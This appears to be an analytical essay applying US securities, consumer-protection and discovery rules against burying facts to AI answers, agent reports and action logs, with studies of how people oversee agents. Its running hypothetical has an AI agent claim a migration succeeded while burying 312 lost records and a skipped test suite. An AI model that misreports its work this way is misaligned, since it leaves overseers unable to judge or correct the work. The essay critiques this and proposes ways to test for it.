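# Applying legal duties against burying information to AI answers, reports and action logs

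## Legal duties against burying facts, and the AI outputs they might govern

Burial means disclosing a true fact in a place, form or volume that makes its intended reader likely to miss the fact or its significance. An anti-burial duty is a legal rule about where or how a party must disclose a fact, rather than whether it must. United States law contains several. Under securities law, a company has not properly disclosed a fact if it puts the fact where shareholders will miss it. Consumer-protection law limits what an advertiser may leave to fine print, and the rules of civil litigation stop a party from handing over documents in a disorganized mass. Courts and regulators developed these duties for prospectuses, advertisements and litigation documents. People now also rely on long AI-written texts to make decisions, and the duties can supply requirements for those texts to the extent that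 the comparison holds.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools) to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent drops 312 records that fail a format check and skips one of the company's five test suites. It then writes a 1,500-word report, which it opens by stating that the migration succeeded. A 6,000-entry log of the agent's tool calls and their results follows the report. An employee, the overseer, has to decide from the report and the log whether to accept the work.

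Suppose the agent truthfully writes on the last page that 312 records failed format validation and are missing from the new database. In a literal sense it has disclosed the loss, because the overseer received a text that states it. American courts have answered the same defence from companies.

### The buried facts doctrine

In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), a case about share purchases at a family-owned ladder maker, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit stated that a company's disclosure is inadequate if the way it is presented conceals or obscures the fact. A company can do this by hiding the fact in a long document, or by disclosing it in pieces so that a reasonable shareholder would not see how they connect or what they mean together.

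The older decisions that the court cited show different ways to bury a true fact. In *Kohn v. American Metal Climax* (1971), shareholders voting on a merger received some 200 pages. The opinion that the deal was fair appeared in bold type on page 2, while the conflicts of interest of the directors and of the advisers who gave that opinion appeared in appendices near the end. In *National Home Products v. Gray* (1976), the facts were scattered. *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015), a law column in Inquirer Business, says the company had sued its former president over a $936,000 loss on tobacco stocks. The proxy statement mentioned the suit on page 20 and, on page 10, linked it to the loss, but the amount appeared only in a separate forty-page financial statement. The judge found a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder studying all 80 pages would fail to connect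 the three facts.

The prospectus in *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester* (1977) had a different flaw. It stated early on that shareholders' voting rights would stay much as they were, but a note on its penultimate page disclosed that a court order had already struck down the voting scheme in question. The company's president later wrote to shareholders with the correct position. Inquirer Business reports that his letter did not repair the damage because he never told them to disregard what the prospectus had said, which left them with two conflicting statements.

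Delaware, whose law governs many American corporations, applies the same doctrine. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Richard Vento v. Robert J. Curry, et al* (2017) concerned a shareholder vote needed for a merger. Morgan Stanley had advised that the deal was fair, and an affiliate of the bank was lending part of the money for it. The company disclosed the bank's $13 million advisory fee but said only that the bank would receive "additional fees" for the financing. The defendants argued that shareholders could work out the amount from two documents. A table in the 248-page registration statement listed $14.025 million in financing fees, and another filing showed, about 100 pages in, that the affiliate was providing 40 percent of the debt. Multiplying the two gives about $5.6 million. The judge said shareholders should not have to go on a "scavenger hunt". He added that the result would still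 be a guess, since the bank might have negotiated a larger share of the fees than its share of the loan. He halted the vote until five days after the company published the amount and the bank's other interests in the deal.

These duties do not require every important fact to appear on page one. In *Werner*, the company had described the disputed stock plan in one continuous passage of a letter to shareholders and again in a single note to the annual report. The Third Circuit thought that sufficient, and the plaintiffs lost their burial claim. Greco (2017), in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings*, surveyed the Delaware decisions and found no bright-line rule; footnotes and exhibits sometimes suffice. Two weeks before *Vento*, the same Delaware court accepted that a bank had adequately disclosed a shareholding in its own 319-page filing. Greco reconciles the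 two outcomes by asking how significant the fact was and whether shareholders would reasonably look where it appeared. In the earlier case, the bank held a larger stake in its own client than in the other side, so it had no material conflict to disclose.

The rulings on leaving arithmetic to the reader are harder to reconcile. In another part of *Werner*, managers stood to gain from a change in the terms of their stock, and the company had not disclosed how much. The Third Circuit gave a formula shareholders could have used to calculate the gain from earlier annual reports, and held that the missing figure was therefore not material. The best distinction seems to be that, in the court's view, the inputs in *Werner* determined the answer, whereas those in *Vento* left the reader guessing. This distinction is not very satisfying, because a shareholder has to think of doing the calculation in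 either case.

The agent's report on the 312 lost records would not be at fault for its length alone, since 1,500 words is far shorter than 80 pages, let alone 200. But it announces success without qualification in its opening line and discloses the loss of customer data two pages later. That looks more like *Blanchette* than like *Kohn*, and *Blanchette* did not depend on page count. A later Delaware decision that Greco discusses limited *Blanchette* to late disclosures that "radically changed" significant information in the body of the document. Much therefore depends on whether losing 312 records out of 40,000, a little under 0.8 percent, changes what "succeeded" means to this overseer. It surely does if the records belong to customers with unpaid invoices, but perhaps not if they are dead duplicates.

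Scattering the fact would be worse. The agent could write on the first page that it read 40,000 records and on the second that the new database holds 39,688, and mention the rejections only in the log. An overseer could subtract to get the exact shortfall, 312, which is easier than the arithmetic in *Vento*. But she will do so only if she already suspects a shortfall, and she can't learn from the result which customers are missing or why.

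### Half-truths and silence

The buried facts doctrine deals with facts that appear somewhere. The skipped test suite may appear nowhere in the report, and then a different rule applies. A half-truth is a literally true statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it. Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a central anti-fraud rule for trading in securities, prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths alike. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable reader would probably consider it important to the decision at hand.)

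In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far the rule applies to silence. A subsidiary of Macquarie stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulfur content near 3 percent. In 2016 an international body capped the sulfur content of shipping fuel at 0.5 percent, effective by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that demand for its storage had dropped, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent. Investors sued, arguing that a separate SEC regulation, Item 303, required the company to describe known trends likely to affect its results, and that breaching Item 303 was enough to make the silence fraudulent.

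The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) covers "statements made", so a plaintiff must first identify a statement and then show that the missing fact made it misleading. The rule does not cover pure omission, where a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. The Court's example of a half-truth was a seller who mentions two new roads that may run near his land but not a third that might cut through it. It also compared pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

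The SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself after the ruling. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also imposes liability for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement, even if the omission makes nothing else in the document misleading. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide what counts as a statement made, or when a statement misleads as a half-truth.

The migration report raises both of those undecided questions. The case is easy if the agent names the four test suites that passed and leaves out the fifth, which is like mentioning two roads and not the third. If the agent writes nothing about testing, its silence about the skipped suite looks like a pure omission, except that it did write that the migration succeeded. Whether "succeeded" implies that somebody ran the tests depends on what people in that company ordinarily mean by it.

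Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, argues that the Court drew the line in the wrong place. On his account, Item 303 works as a template, because investors know that a company must list every trend that meets the instructions. If a company lists two trends and omits a third, the list as a whole is a misleading statement. He concedes that a company that openly refused to fill in the template would deceive nobody, because investors would know that something was missing. The argument has force for AI outputs, which people often request in a fixed form. If the company's instructions to an agent call for a section on tests, and the agent covers four suites without comment, the overseer will conclude that there were four. An agent that writes "I do not report on testing" is unhelpful but does not mislead anyone.

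Pure silence may also be uncommon here because an AI system nearly always responds to a request. Langevoort goes back to *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), in which a merchant who had learned that the War of 1812 was over bought tobacco from a seller who had not heard. Chief Justice Marshall found no general duty to share the news. But the buyer had kept quiet when the seller asked whether there was any, and Marshall sent the case back for further proceedings on that point. An AI system's user has likewise usually asked a question or set a task, and that request gives meaning to what the system leaves out.

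Langevoort's explanation for the half-truth rule also bears on how strictly the rule should apply to AI systems. He notes that it is puzzling why anyone in a hard bargain would assume more than the literal words, since a careful buyer would ask. The rule makes sense where the listener has grounds for trust, and more so where she has no practical way to seek assurance. His example is a local who gives a stranger accurate directions to a restaurant without mentioning that it has closed. An overseer has similar grounds for trust, since she delegated the work to the agent and is not bargaining with it. But she can seek assurance more easily than an investor can, because she can ask the agent a follow-up question in seconds. That weakens the case for a strict rule only slightly, because she would have to know there was a fifth suite before she could ask about it.

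Applying the *Macquarie* distinction directly to AI would also create a bad incentive. A model trained only to avoid half-truths could comply by writing less. An agent that never mentions testing would be less likely to break the rule than one that mentions four test suites out of five, even though its overseer would know less.

### Whether to disclose, and where

So a rule against half-truths needs a duty to disclose, and that duty needs rules on where the facts appear. Delaware courts have combined the first two, holding that what a board tells its stockholders must contain the material facts and must not describe events in a materially misleading way. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania came closer to a rule on placement in *Allen v. Penn Central Company* (1972), where it said that a proxy statement can be free of major misstatements and still fail if a reasonable shareholder reading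 it as a whole would not learn the real nature of the proposal. The court also repeated an appeals court's warning against nit-picking, since anyone can find trivial omissions in a long document.

In American civil litigation, a similar duty covers how documents are organized. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A party that wants to hide a damaging memo without withholding it can deliver it in a mass of irrelevant paper, in no order. The federal rules bar this by requiring a party to produce documents either as it ordinarily keeps them or sorted and labelled to match the requests. This duty differs from the securities rules in a way that matters for AI. Nobody wrote the documents as a single message to the other side, so a court cannot sensibly ask whether the important page is prominent enough, only whether the recipient has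 a fair chance of finding it.

The distinction between whether a fact must be disclosed and where it must appear matters to anyone who writes requirements. The buried facts doctrine treats a badly placed disclosure as though the company had not made it, so it applies only when another rule required the disclosure or a statement misleads without it. If nothing required the agent to report dropped records, and "succeeded" were fair without them, hiding the 312 on the last page would breach no duty. An instruction only to "report all dropped records" still lets the agent report them on the last page.

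### Answers, final reports and action logs

AI systems produce at least three kinds of text that a duty against burying facts might govern. An answer is a model's reply to a user's question. A final report is the message in which an agent tells its user what it did and what resulted. An action log is the record that the surrounding software, not the agent, keeps of the agent's tool calls and their results.

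| Output | Who writes it | Who reads it | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model | The user who asked | Documents the user supplied or the model retrieved; otherwise only outside knowledge |
| Final report | The agent | The overseer | The action log, and the finished work |
| Action log | The surrounding software | Engineers, auditors and other AI systems; the overseer now and then | The state of the systems the agent changed |

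The last column matters most in deciding which duties can be tested. A speaker can bury a fact only if it had that fact. A checker can easily establish this for a final report, because the log holds 312 rejections. The agent therefore had the information, and what remains is to check what it did with it. This is often harder to establish for an answer. If a user gives a model a lease and asks whether to sign, the lease shows what the model could have mentioned. But if the model answers from its training alone, no record shows what it had available, and an outsider cannot easily tell a buried or omitted fact from one the model never produced.

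Answers and final reports resemble the prospectus. Someone composes them for a reader and chooses what comes first, and rules on placement apply to those choices. The action log is closer to the truckload of documents. Its length and order follow from what the agent did, so a rule requiring prominence would have little effect, and a duty to organize and label would fall mainly on whoever built the logging software. The distinction is not absolute, because an agent can shape the log without writing any of it. An agent that moves all 40,000 records with one script, and sets the script to suppress errors, leaves a shorter and less informative log than an agent that works in batches.

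*Vento* weighs against any argument by a developer that the log makes up for omissions in the final report because the overseer received both. Common sense usually does too, since the overseer would have 6,000 entries to search. But a report can properly rely on a log if it does so explicitly. Greco advises companies that rely on an earlier filing to refer shareholders to it expressly and explain what they can find there. The agent could do the same by stating on the first page that it dropped 312 records and naming the log entries that list them.

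### What a requirement on outputs can be

A rule based on these duties could take several forms, which differ in who can enforce them and how exact their wording must be.

A developer can put a duty against burying facts in a specification, a document setting out how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. A specification applies to every use of the model, and the developer can train the model to follow it. The wording can also be loose, since the developer interprets its own text. The weakness of a specification is that only the developer can close a gap between it and the model's behaviour, though outsiders can point one out.

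An evaluation is a test with a scoring rule, and it carries no penalty if the agent does badly. For the buried facts doctrine, an evaluator could give an agent a migration task in which 312 records are bound to fail, show the final report to readers for a fixed time, and ask them how many records went missing. The evaluator can run the same migration a thousand times and measure how often the report buries the failures. A court never gets such a rate, because a judge sees one prospectus, usually after a dispute has begun. However, the test has to be more precise than the legal standard. A judge can use "a reasonable shareholder" as guidance, but an evaluator needs to specify who the readers are, how long they have and what they must be able to report afterwards.

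Contract terms bind only the parties, so they can be as specific as the work requires. The company in the example could require the first paragraph of any migration report to state how many records were not transferred, and reserve the right to refuse the work if it doesn't. The company could enforce this term without proving that anyone was misled or meant to mislead.

A law would bind developers and vendors who never agreed to it. Legislators would probably have to write it in general terms, as securities regulators did, and leave courts to work out over years what counts as buried. At its best, a legal rule can stop people from deciding before they have the facts. In *Vento*, the judge blocked the vote until the missing figure was disclosed, reasoning that damages paid afterwards are a poor substitute for an informed decision. For the migration, the comparable remedy would be to withhold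 acceptance until the agent or its vendor has put the 312 records where the overseer will see them, while the old database still exists.

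## Whose reading counts, and which facts matter to that reader

A rule against burying facts has to specify which reader might miss them and which facts are important, because most of a 1,500-word report has to come after the first paragraph. American securities law uses a hypothetical "reasonable investor" for both. A fact matters if it would matter to that investor, and it is buried if that investor would fail to find or understand it in the document. The people and programs that read AI outputs may be very different from that investor, and researchers have begun to measure how some of them read.

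### The test of importance

The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National, and a shareholder sued over facts missing from the proxy statement. The appeals court had counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

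The shareholder need only show that the fact would have carried real weight in her deliberations or, in the Court's other phrasing, significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to her. She doesn't have to prove that it would have changed her vote.

The Court worried that under a looser test, managers afraid of liability might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A duty to disclose everything would therefore bury important facts, which the other rules try to prevent. The warning applies more strongly to an AI agent, which can add another thousand words with almost no effort.

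The Court decided part of the case by looking at the total mix of information. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that another National executive chaired its executive committee. But it prominently disclosed National's 34 percent holding, its five nominees on TSC's board and their jobs at National, so the Court would not hold that the chairmanships were material as a matter of law. The Court added that omitting the shareholding and the nominees would have been misleading, whether or not National controlled TSC.

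Under *TSC*, courts should also resolve doubts about how critical a fact was in favour of the shareholders, because management controls what the proxy statement contains. This rule is in tension with the warning against burying shareholders in trivial information. The two are consistent if only serious doubts count, and the bare possibility that somebody might care about a fact is not enough.

Other facts matter because of what they may lead to. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court had to decide when preliminary merger talks become material, given that such talks often come to nothing. Drawing on an earlier appeals court decision, in a passage that Open Textbooks reprints, the Court said that materiality depends on balancing the probability of an event against its anticipated magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. An evaluator might read this as multiplication, so that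 a 1 percent chance of losing $5 million counts the same as a 50 percent chance of losing $100,000, since each has an expected cost of $50,000. But the Court spoke only of balancing, which leaves room to give rare disasters extra weight.

### Which facts of the migration are material

The 312 missing records meet the *TSC* test, because a reasonable person would want to know that some customers are not in the new database before deciding whether to accept the work. Their small share of the total, 0.78 percent, is a weak defence. Companies have long asked for numerical cut-offs, but Rose (2017), in *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law*, recounts that the SEC's staff rejected a purely quantitative approach in 1999. The Supreme Court, Rose adds, has turned down other bright-line tests because they would show companies how to commit fraud safely. A rule that excused losses below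 1 percent would let an agent drop 399 of the 40,000 customers without reporting it.

The agent knows that the 312 records failed a format check but can't tell whether they are dead duplicates, so the rule on doubtful cases favours telling the overseer. If the agent had matched each one to a record that did transfer, a line further down the report would probably be enough.

Nothing has yet gone wrong because of the skipped test suite, so *Basic* fits this case better. Suppose the suite covers invoicing, 2 percent of such migrations contain a fault it would catch, and such a fault costs $100,000 to fix. The expected cost of skipping the suite is then $2,000. If the suite only checks the colours of a login page, the expected cost is close to nothing. The agent may be unable to estimate either the probability or the cost of a fault, but it can say what the suite covers and let the overseer judge.

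The formula leaves out what the reader can do with the fact. A shareholder who learns of merger talks usually can't investigate them, but an overseer who learns that a test suite was skipped can run it, perhaps in an hour. That makes the skipped suite worth reporting even when a fault is unlikely, and I would count it as material unless the suite is plainly trivial.

Most of the 6,000 log entries fail both tests. The agent may have retried a dropped connection a dozen times, or created a temporary table and deleted it. Reporting each of these would make the 312 harder to find. But a dozen retries would be material if each one had sent a customer a payment request.

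The total mix helps in judging the facts in between. If the agent states near the top of its report that 312 records are missing and where to find the list, the fact that 290 of them failed on the postcode field adds little, much as the chairmanships added little in *TSC*. But if the agent mentions trouble with postcodes and leaves out the missing customer records, the overseer has no idea of the loss.

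### The readers the law imagines

Courts assume that a reasonable investor reads a great deal. In *In re ProShares Trust Securities Litigation* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit considered funds that aimed to return a multiple of a market index's daily movement, such as twice the movement or its inverse. Because daily gains and losses compound, someone who held such a fund for months could lose money even after guessing the index's direction correctly. Investors who had lost money this way complained that the prospectuses warned only that results might "diverge significantly" from the index, not that they could lose money. The court read the prospectuses "cover-to-cover" and disagreed, because other passages made the phrase's meaning clear by explaining the daily objective, the compounding and the danger of dramatic losses.

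The same opinion repeats the rule that a prospectus may not bury material matters beneath other information. It is a little odd to combine that rule with a reader who finishes every page, since she cannot miss a plain sentence merely because it comes late. She can still miss a fact if the document obscures its meaning or scatters its parts.

The Second Circuit recognized that the audience for a prospectus includes both financial analysts and untutored lay people. Companies need not write as if for children in kindergarten, but hints that only an analyst's "sensitive antennae" would pick up are not enough. The court also refused to treat the funds' later, clearer wording as proof that the earlier wording was inadequate, because doing so would discourage companies from improving their disclosures. Similarly, if a developer's next agent puts the count of dropped records first, that probably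 shouldn't be treated as proof that the earlier agent's reports were inadequate.

The U.S. Supreme Court described a similar reader in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a case about when a company's stated opinion misleads. The Court's investor reads each statement in light of the surrounding text, including hedges and disclaimers, but also expects an opinion to rest on a suitable inquiry. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may therefore mislead her if it never consulted a lawyer. The same expectation counts against the migration report, because an overseer who reads that the migration succeeded may fairly assume that the agent ran the tests meant to establish it.

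Presuming that someone has read the whole document is more tolerable for a prospectus than for an agent's report, because many people read a prospectus, and an analyst who notices something on page 180 can warn the others. The migration report may have only one reader, with nobody else to point out what that person missed.

Consumer-protection law expects less diligence from the reader, who has no general obligation to look for disclosures. According to LawShelf, a publisher of legal course texts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires online legal disclosures to be in a form that the average web consumer would understand, and the website's owner is responsible for making sure that consumers receive proper notice.

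A third kind of reader is the electronic agent, which is covered by the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model statute on software licences and similar contracts offered to the American states. In the text hosted by the law firm Steptoe, a term is conspicuous to a person if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. A term meant to evoke a response from an electronic agent is conspicuous if its form would let a "reasonably configured electronic agent" take it into account or react to it without a human reviewing the record. Legislators used "electronic agent" to mean ordinary automation. A bill before the Maine Legislature, for example, defined it as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to electronic records without review by an individual. A subcommittee report also hosted by Steptoe mentions at least two states that enacted UCITA.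 These were Virginia and Maryland, and no others followed, so its definition of "conspicuous" is more useful as a drafting idea than as authority.

A lay user who asks a model whether to sign a lease is like the consumer in the FTC's deception standard. If she doesn't know what a break clause is, she will learn very little from an answer that mentions one without explaining it.

The overseer of the migration is harder to classify. She can follow technical language at least as well as the reasonable investor, and she needs no explanation of "failed format validation". But she may not read 1,500 words to the end, let alone 6,000 log entries. Securities law assumes a reader who is both able and diligent, and a requirement on agents' reports should treat those two qualities separately. It should allow vocabulary that an expert would understand but require an arrangement that works for someone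 with only a few minutes to read.

A monitoring model, an AI system that checks another system's reports or logs, comes closest to UCITA's electronic agent. If it reads long texts reliably, a labelled field that always holds the number of rejected records helps it more than bold type or placement in the first paragraph. Such a field could be enough for the monitor, but the human overseer might never open the file that contains it. A company that relies on both readers should test the report on each.

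### How people read agents' work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. The agent shows a trace, a running account of its plans, actions and summaries, with screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some knowledge of agents.

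In the first study, participants supervised three jobs at the same time. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The estimate was material because the answer depended on it. On another job, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart held two. Participants complained that the traces were verbose and repetitive. Since nobody worked with a shorter trace, the study can't separate the effect of length from that of supervising three jobs at once.

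The researchers next tested three summary formats on finished jobs. Participants assessed wrong answers correctly 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text and clickable citations, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why participants did worst with the flowchart. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find. The checklist took longest, nearly nine minutes a task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each format had its own tasks, so some of the differences between formats may come from the tasks.

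In a controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four in the original display and four in a redesign that linked the checklist and assumptions to the trace. A timer turned red after five minutes, but nobody had to stop. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

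| | Original display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants using the redesign caught errors faster but did not catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95 percent interval for the effect on accuracy runs from moderate harm to large benefit, and the interval for confidence in accepted errors only just excludes zero.

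The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. Moving a claim to the top of the page makes it easier to find but no more likely to be true. In the migration, a green mark beside "all records transferred" would be worse than the long report.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) suggests how developers check agents' work outside a laboratory. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Afterwards, many skimmed its output and summaries, trusted that it had followed the agreed plan, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that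 reviewing test results is easier than going through the code.

This makes the skipped test suite more important than its expected harm alone would suggest. If the overseer reads test results instead of code, she loses part of the only check she was going to make. And if she approved a plan that listed five suites, she will probably assume that all five ran.

Reading habits also varied with the stakes. A developer on a larger system said he read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews are more than a year old and concern fairly small tasks. The researchers think the size of the tasks may explain why so few people monitored agents as they worked. Longer tasks could make monitoring more or less common.

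Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script for copying data between Excel files. All four paid close attention while planning. Once the agent started producing text, two looked away from the laptop, and another said the words quoted in the title. In a survey afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. This is weak evidence, since it comes from four people doing one low-stakes task. The number of functions is also hardly material to someone who wants a correct spreadsheet, so forgetting it doesn't suggest that the agent buried anything. One engineer spotted inconsistencies in the output and went back to correct the agent, which suggests that people look harder once they have a reason to. *The Vibe Paradox*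 (2026), a brain-recording study, also reports signs of disengagement among developers who worked with an agent, whereas those using non-agentic AI read the code to check changes.

These studies cover technology workers, and none tested lay users. They are enough to show that we shouldn't assume an overseer reads a whole report, but they don't establish how much of it a typical overseer reads.

Readers differ in how much omission they will accept, which complicates the idea of a single reasonable reader. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, got five of six and called that "probably good enough". An overseer of billing data may not accept losing one record in a thousand. Securities law has to use a hypothetical typical investor because a company cannot ask thousands of shareholders what they care about. An agent's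 user can state what matters to her in the instructions, so a hypothetical reasonable overseer is needed only for what she leaves unsaid.

### A timed-reader test

Rather than presume a reader, an evaluator can measure some. A timed-reader test reports the share of intended readers who can state the material fact after *t* minutes with the text:

S(*t*) = readers who can state the fact after *t* minutes ÷ readers tested

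For the migration, the evaluator would first use the log to write down the fact that about 300 customer records are missing from the new database. A reader who remembers "some validation issues" has not stated that fact, because burial includes hiding a fact's significance. The readers should be people who would really oversee such work, and they should be asked to decide whether to accept it. Telling them to look for missing records would measure how well they search. When the time is up, the evaluator takes the report away and asks what, if anything, they would want fixed. After they answer, she asks directly whether records are missing and how many.

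A low share does not establish burial, since some facts are hard to take in wherever they appear. A second group of readers can therefore get the same report with the fact moved to the first sentence. The cost of the placement is the difference between the groups:

Placement cost = S(*t*) with the fact first − S(*t*) with the report as written

A third group reads a version without the fact, to show how many people guess the fact correctly. Suppose that after three minutes, 30 percent of readers of the original can state the loss, compared with 90 percent when it comes first and 5 percent when it is absent. The original placement lowered the share who could state the loss by 60 percentage points, and few of the 30 percent were guessing.

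The choice of *t* can decide the result, so it is better to publish the share for several values of *t* than for one. A company could base these values on how long its own overseers spend on reports. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took a little under four minutes per answer on average. They were being observed, and several said they would make less effort in everyday use, so everyday times may be shorter.

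The test needs more readers than any of these studies had. If nine of twelve readers state the fact, the share is 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 91 percent. With 75 of 100 readers, it narrows to about 66 to 82 percent. Each reader can judge only one version of a given migration, because anyone who has learned of the missing records will look for them the next time.

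Some of the reports should describe migrations in which nothing went wrong. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by opening every report with a warning. The evaluator should also record whether readers accept the work and how sure they are, because the redesigned Magentic-UI display raised confidence in wrong answers.

Testing answers written for lay users requires different readers and probably a shorter time limit. If the reader is a monitoring model, the evaluator would replace the limit in minutes with a fixed computing budget and define UCITA's "reasonably configured" as a named model with a fixed prompt.

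### Writing for careless readers

One objection to this test is that it takes the least attentive reader as its standard, which courts have resisted doing. The proxy statement in *TSC* said that a bank considered the terms fair, partly because of a substantial premium over the market price. It did not say that the bank valued some of the securities on offer at about $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. By the appeals court's arithmetic, the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22 percent to 2. The Supreme Court would not assume that a shareholder looks only at the "bottom line" of an opinion and ignores the reasons for it, so it asked whether the mention of a premium was misleading. It left that question for trial because the companies could still argue that the premium was 14 percent at market prices on the day they set the terms. An agent that has to pass a timed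 test might write for a reader who does look only at the bottom line, and leave out conditions a careful reader needs. Overseers might also stop reading after the first paragraph once they learn that it contains the important things.

Part of the answer is that the reading time *t* can be long. An evaluator who expects diligence can allow half an hour for 1,500 words, and most clearly written reports should then pass. The test also covers only the few facts that somebody has found to be material. The agent can explain its conditions at whatever length they need, and a careful reader loses nothing if the number of missing records comes before those conditions. The people in these studies also may not have been careless. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts their developers took as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can review.

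The Magentic-UI study's finding about confidence makes it harder to dismiss the worry that overseers will stop reading. An evaluator could test this by putting a second material fact, such as the skipped suite, deeper in the report and checking whether fewer readers find it when the 312 records come first. If so, the agent should move both facts up, or say in its opening lines that there is a second problem and where to find it.

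## Prominence: putting material facts where the reader will see them

A timed-reader test shows whether people notice a fact, but it takes dozens of readers, so nobody can run one on every report before an overseer opens it. An agent, or a program that checks agents' reports, needs features it can look for in the text. Rules from two American agencies name such features. The SEC tells companies how to present a standard accounting figure beside a more flattering one of their own, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specifies what goes at the top of a drug's label.

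### Standard figures and flattering ones

Public companies in the United States report their results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish their own measures, which leave out costs that management considers unrepresentative. A common one is adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, usually with further costs excluded. A company could accurately report both a net loss of $10 million and an adjusted EBITDA of $30 million.

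Item 10(e) of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company that presents a non-GAAP measure to present the most directly comparable GAAP figure with "equal or greater prominence". The SEC staff's interpretations in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2022) apply this to earnings releases as well as filings, and list presentations that the staff would count as violations. These include putting the non-GAAP measure first, setting it in bold or larger type, calling it "record performance" without describing the GAAP figure as prominently, and charting or analysing it alone.

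The staff therefore need to decide only whether the company has made the adjusted figure more visible than the net loss, not how visible a net loss should be in a long release. This makes many violations easy to recognize. In a comment reproduced in Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics*, the staff told a company that had discussed adjusted EBITDA before net loss to reverse the order. The list is not a complete definition, since the staff say that prominence generally depends on the facts and circumstances. The rule also looks likely to last. According to Mondaq's *SEC Publishes Proposing Release on Semiannual Reporting*, Item 10(e) would still apply if the SEC adopted its proposal for semiannual reports.

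The agent in the migration could also use a flattering measure and truthfully write that it transferred 100 percent of valid records, because that measure excludes the 312 that failed the format check. It was asked to transfer 40,000 records and transferred 39,688, or 99.2 percent. According to the SEC staff, a company that publishes a ratio based on its own measure must show the same ratio based on the GAAP measure at least as prominently.

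The comparison is possible because companies don't write GAAP. For an agent, the user's request can serve the same purpose, because the agent didn't choose it either. The company asked for 40,000 records and five test suites, so a checker knows which figures to look for beside any claim of success. Answers are harder to check. If a user asks a model whether to sign a lease, no standard figure belongs beside "yes", and a checker would first have to decide which clause weighs most against signing.

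### Ranking the material facts

Item 10(e) settles the order of two figures but doesn't help a writer order twenty material facts. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2003) addresses this problem for the part of an annual report in which managers explain the company's results. Item 303, the provision at issue in *Macquarie*, requires this discussion. The SEC's staff had examined the annual reports of the Fortune 500 and sent comment letters to more than 350 of the companies. Many of the letters were about this discussion. The Commission thought too many companies had made it needlessly long and confusing.

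It asked them to present their most important material information most prominently. One way is a "layered" presentation, in which an overview gives the main points before the detail, or each detailed section opens with the main factors behind the results. The overview shouldn't simply repeat what follows, because duplication can overwhelm readers and hide what matters.

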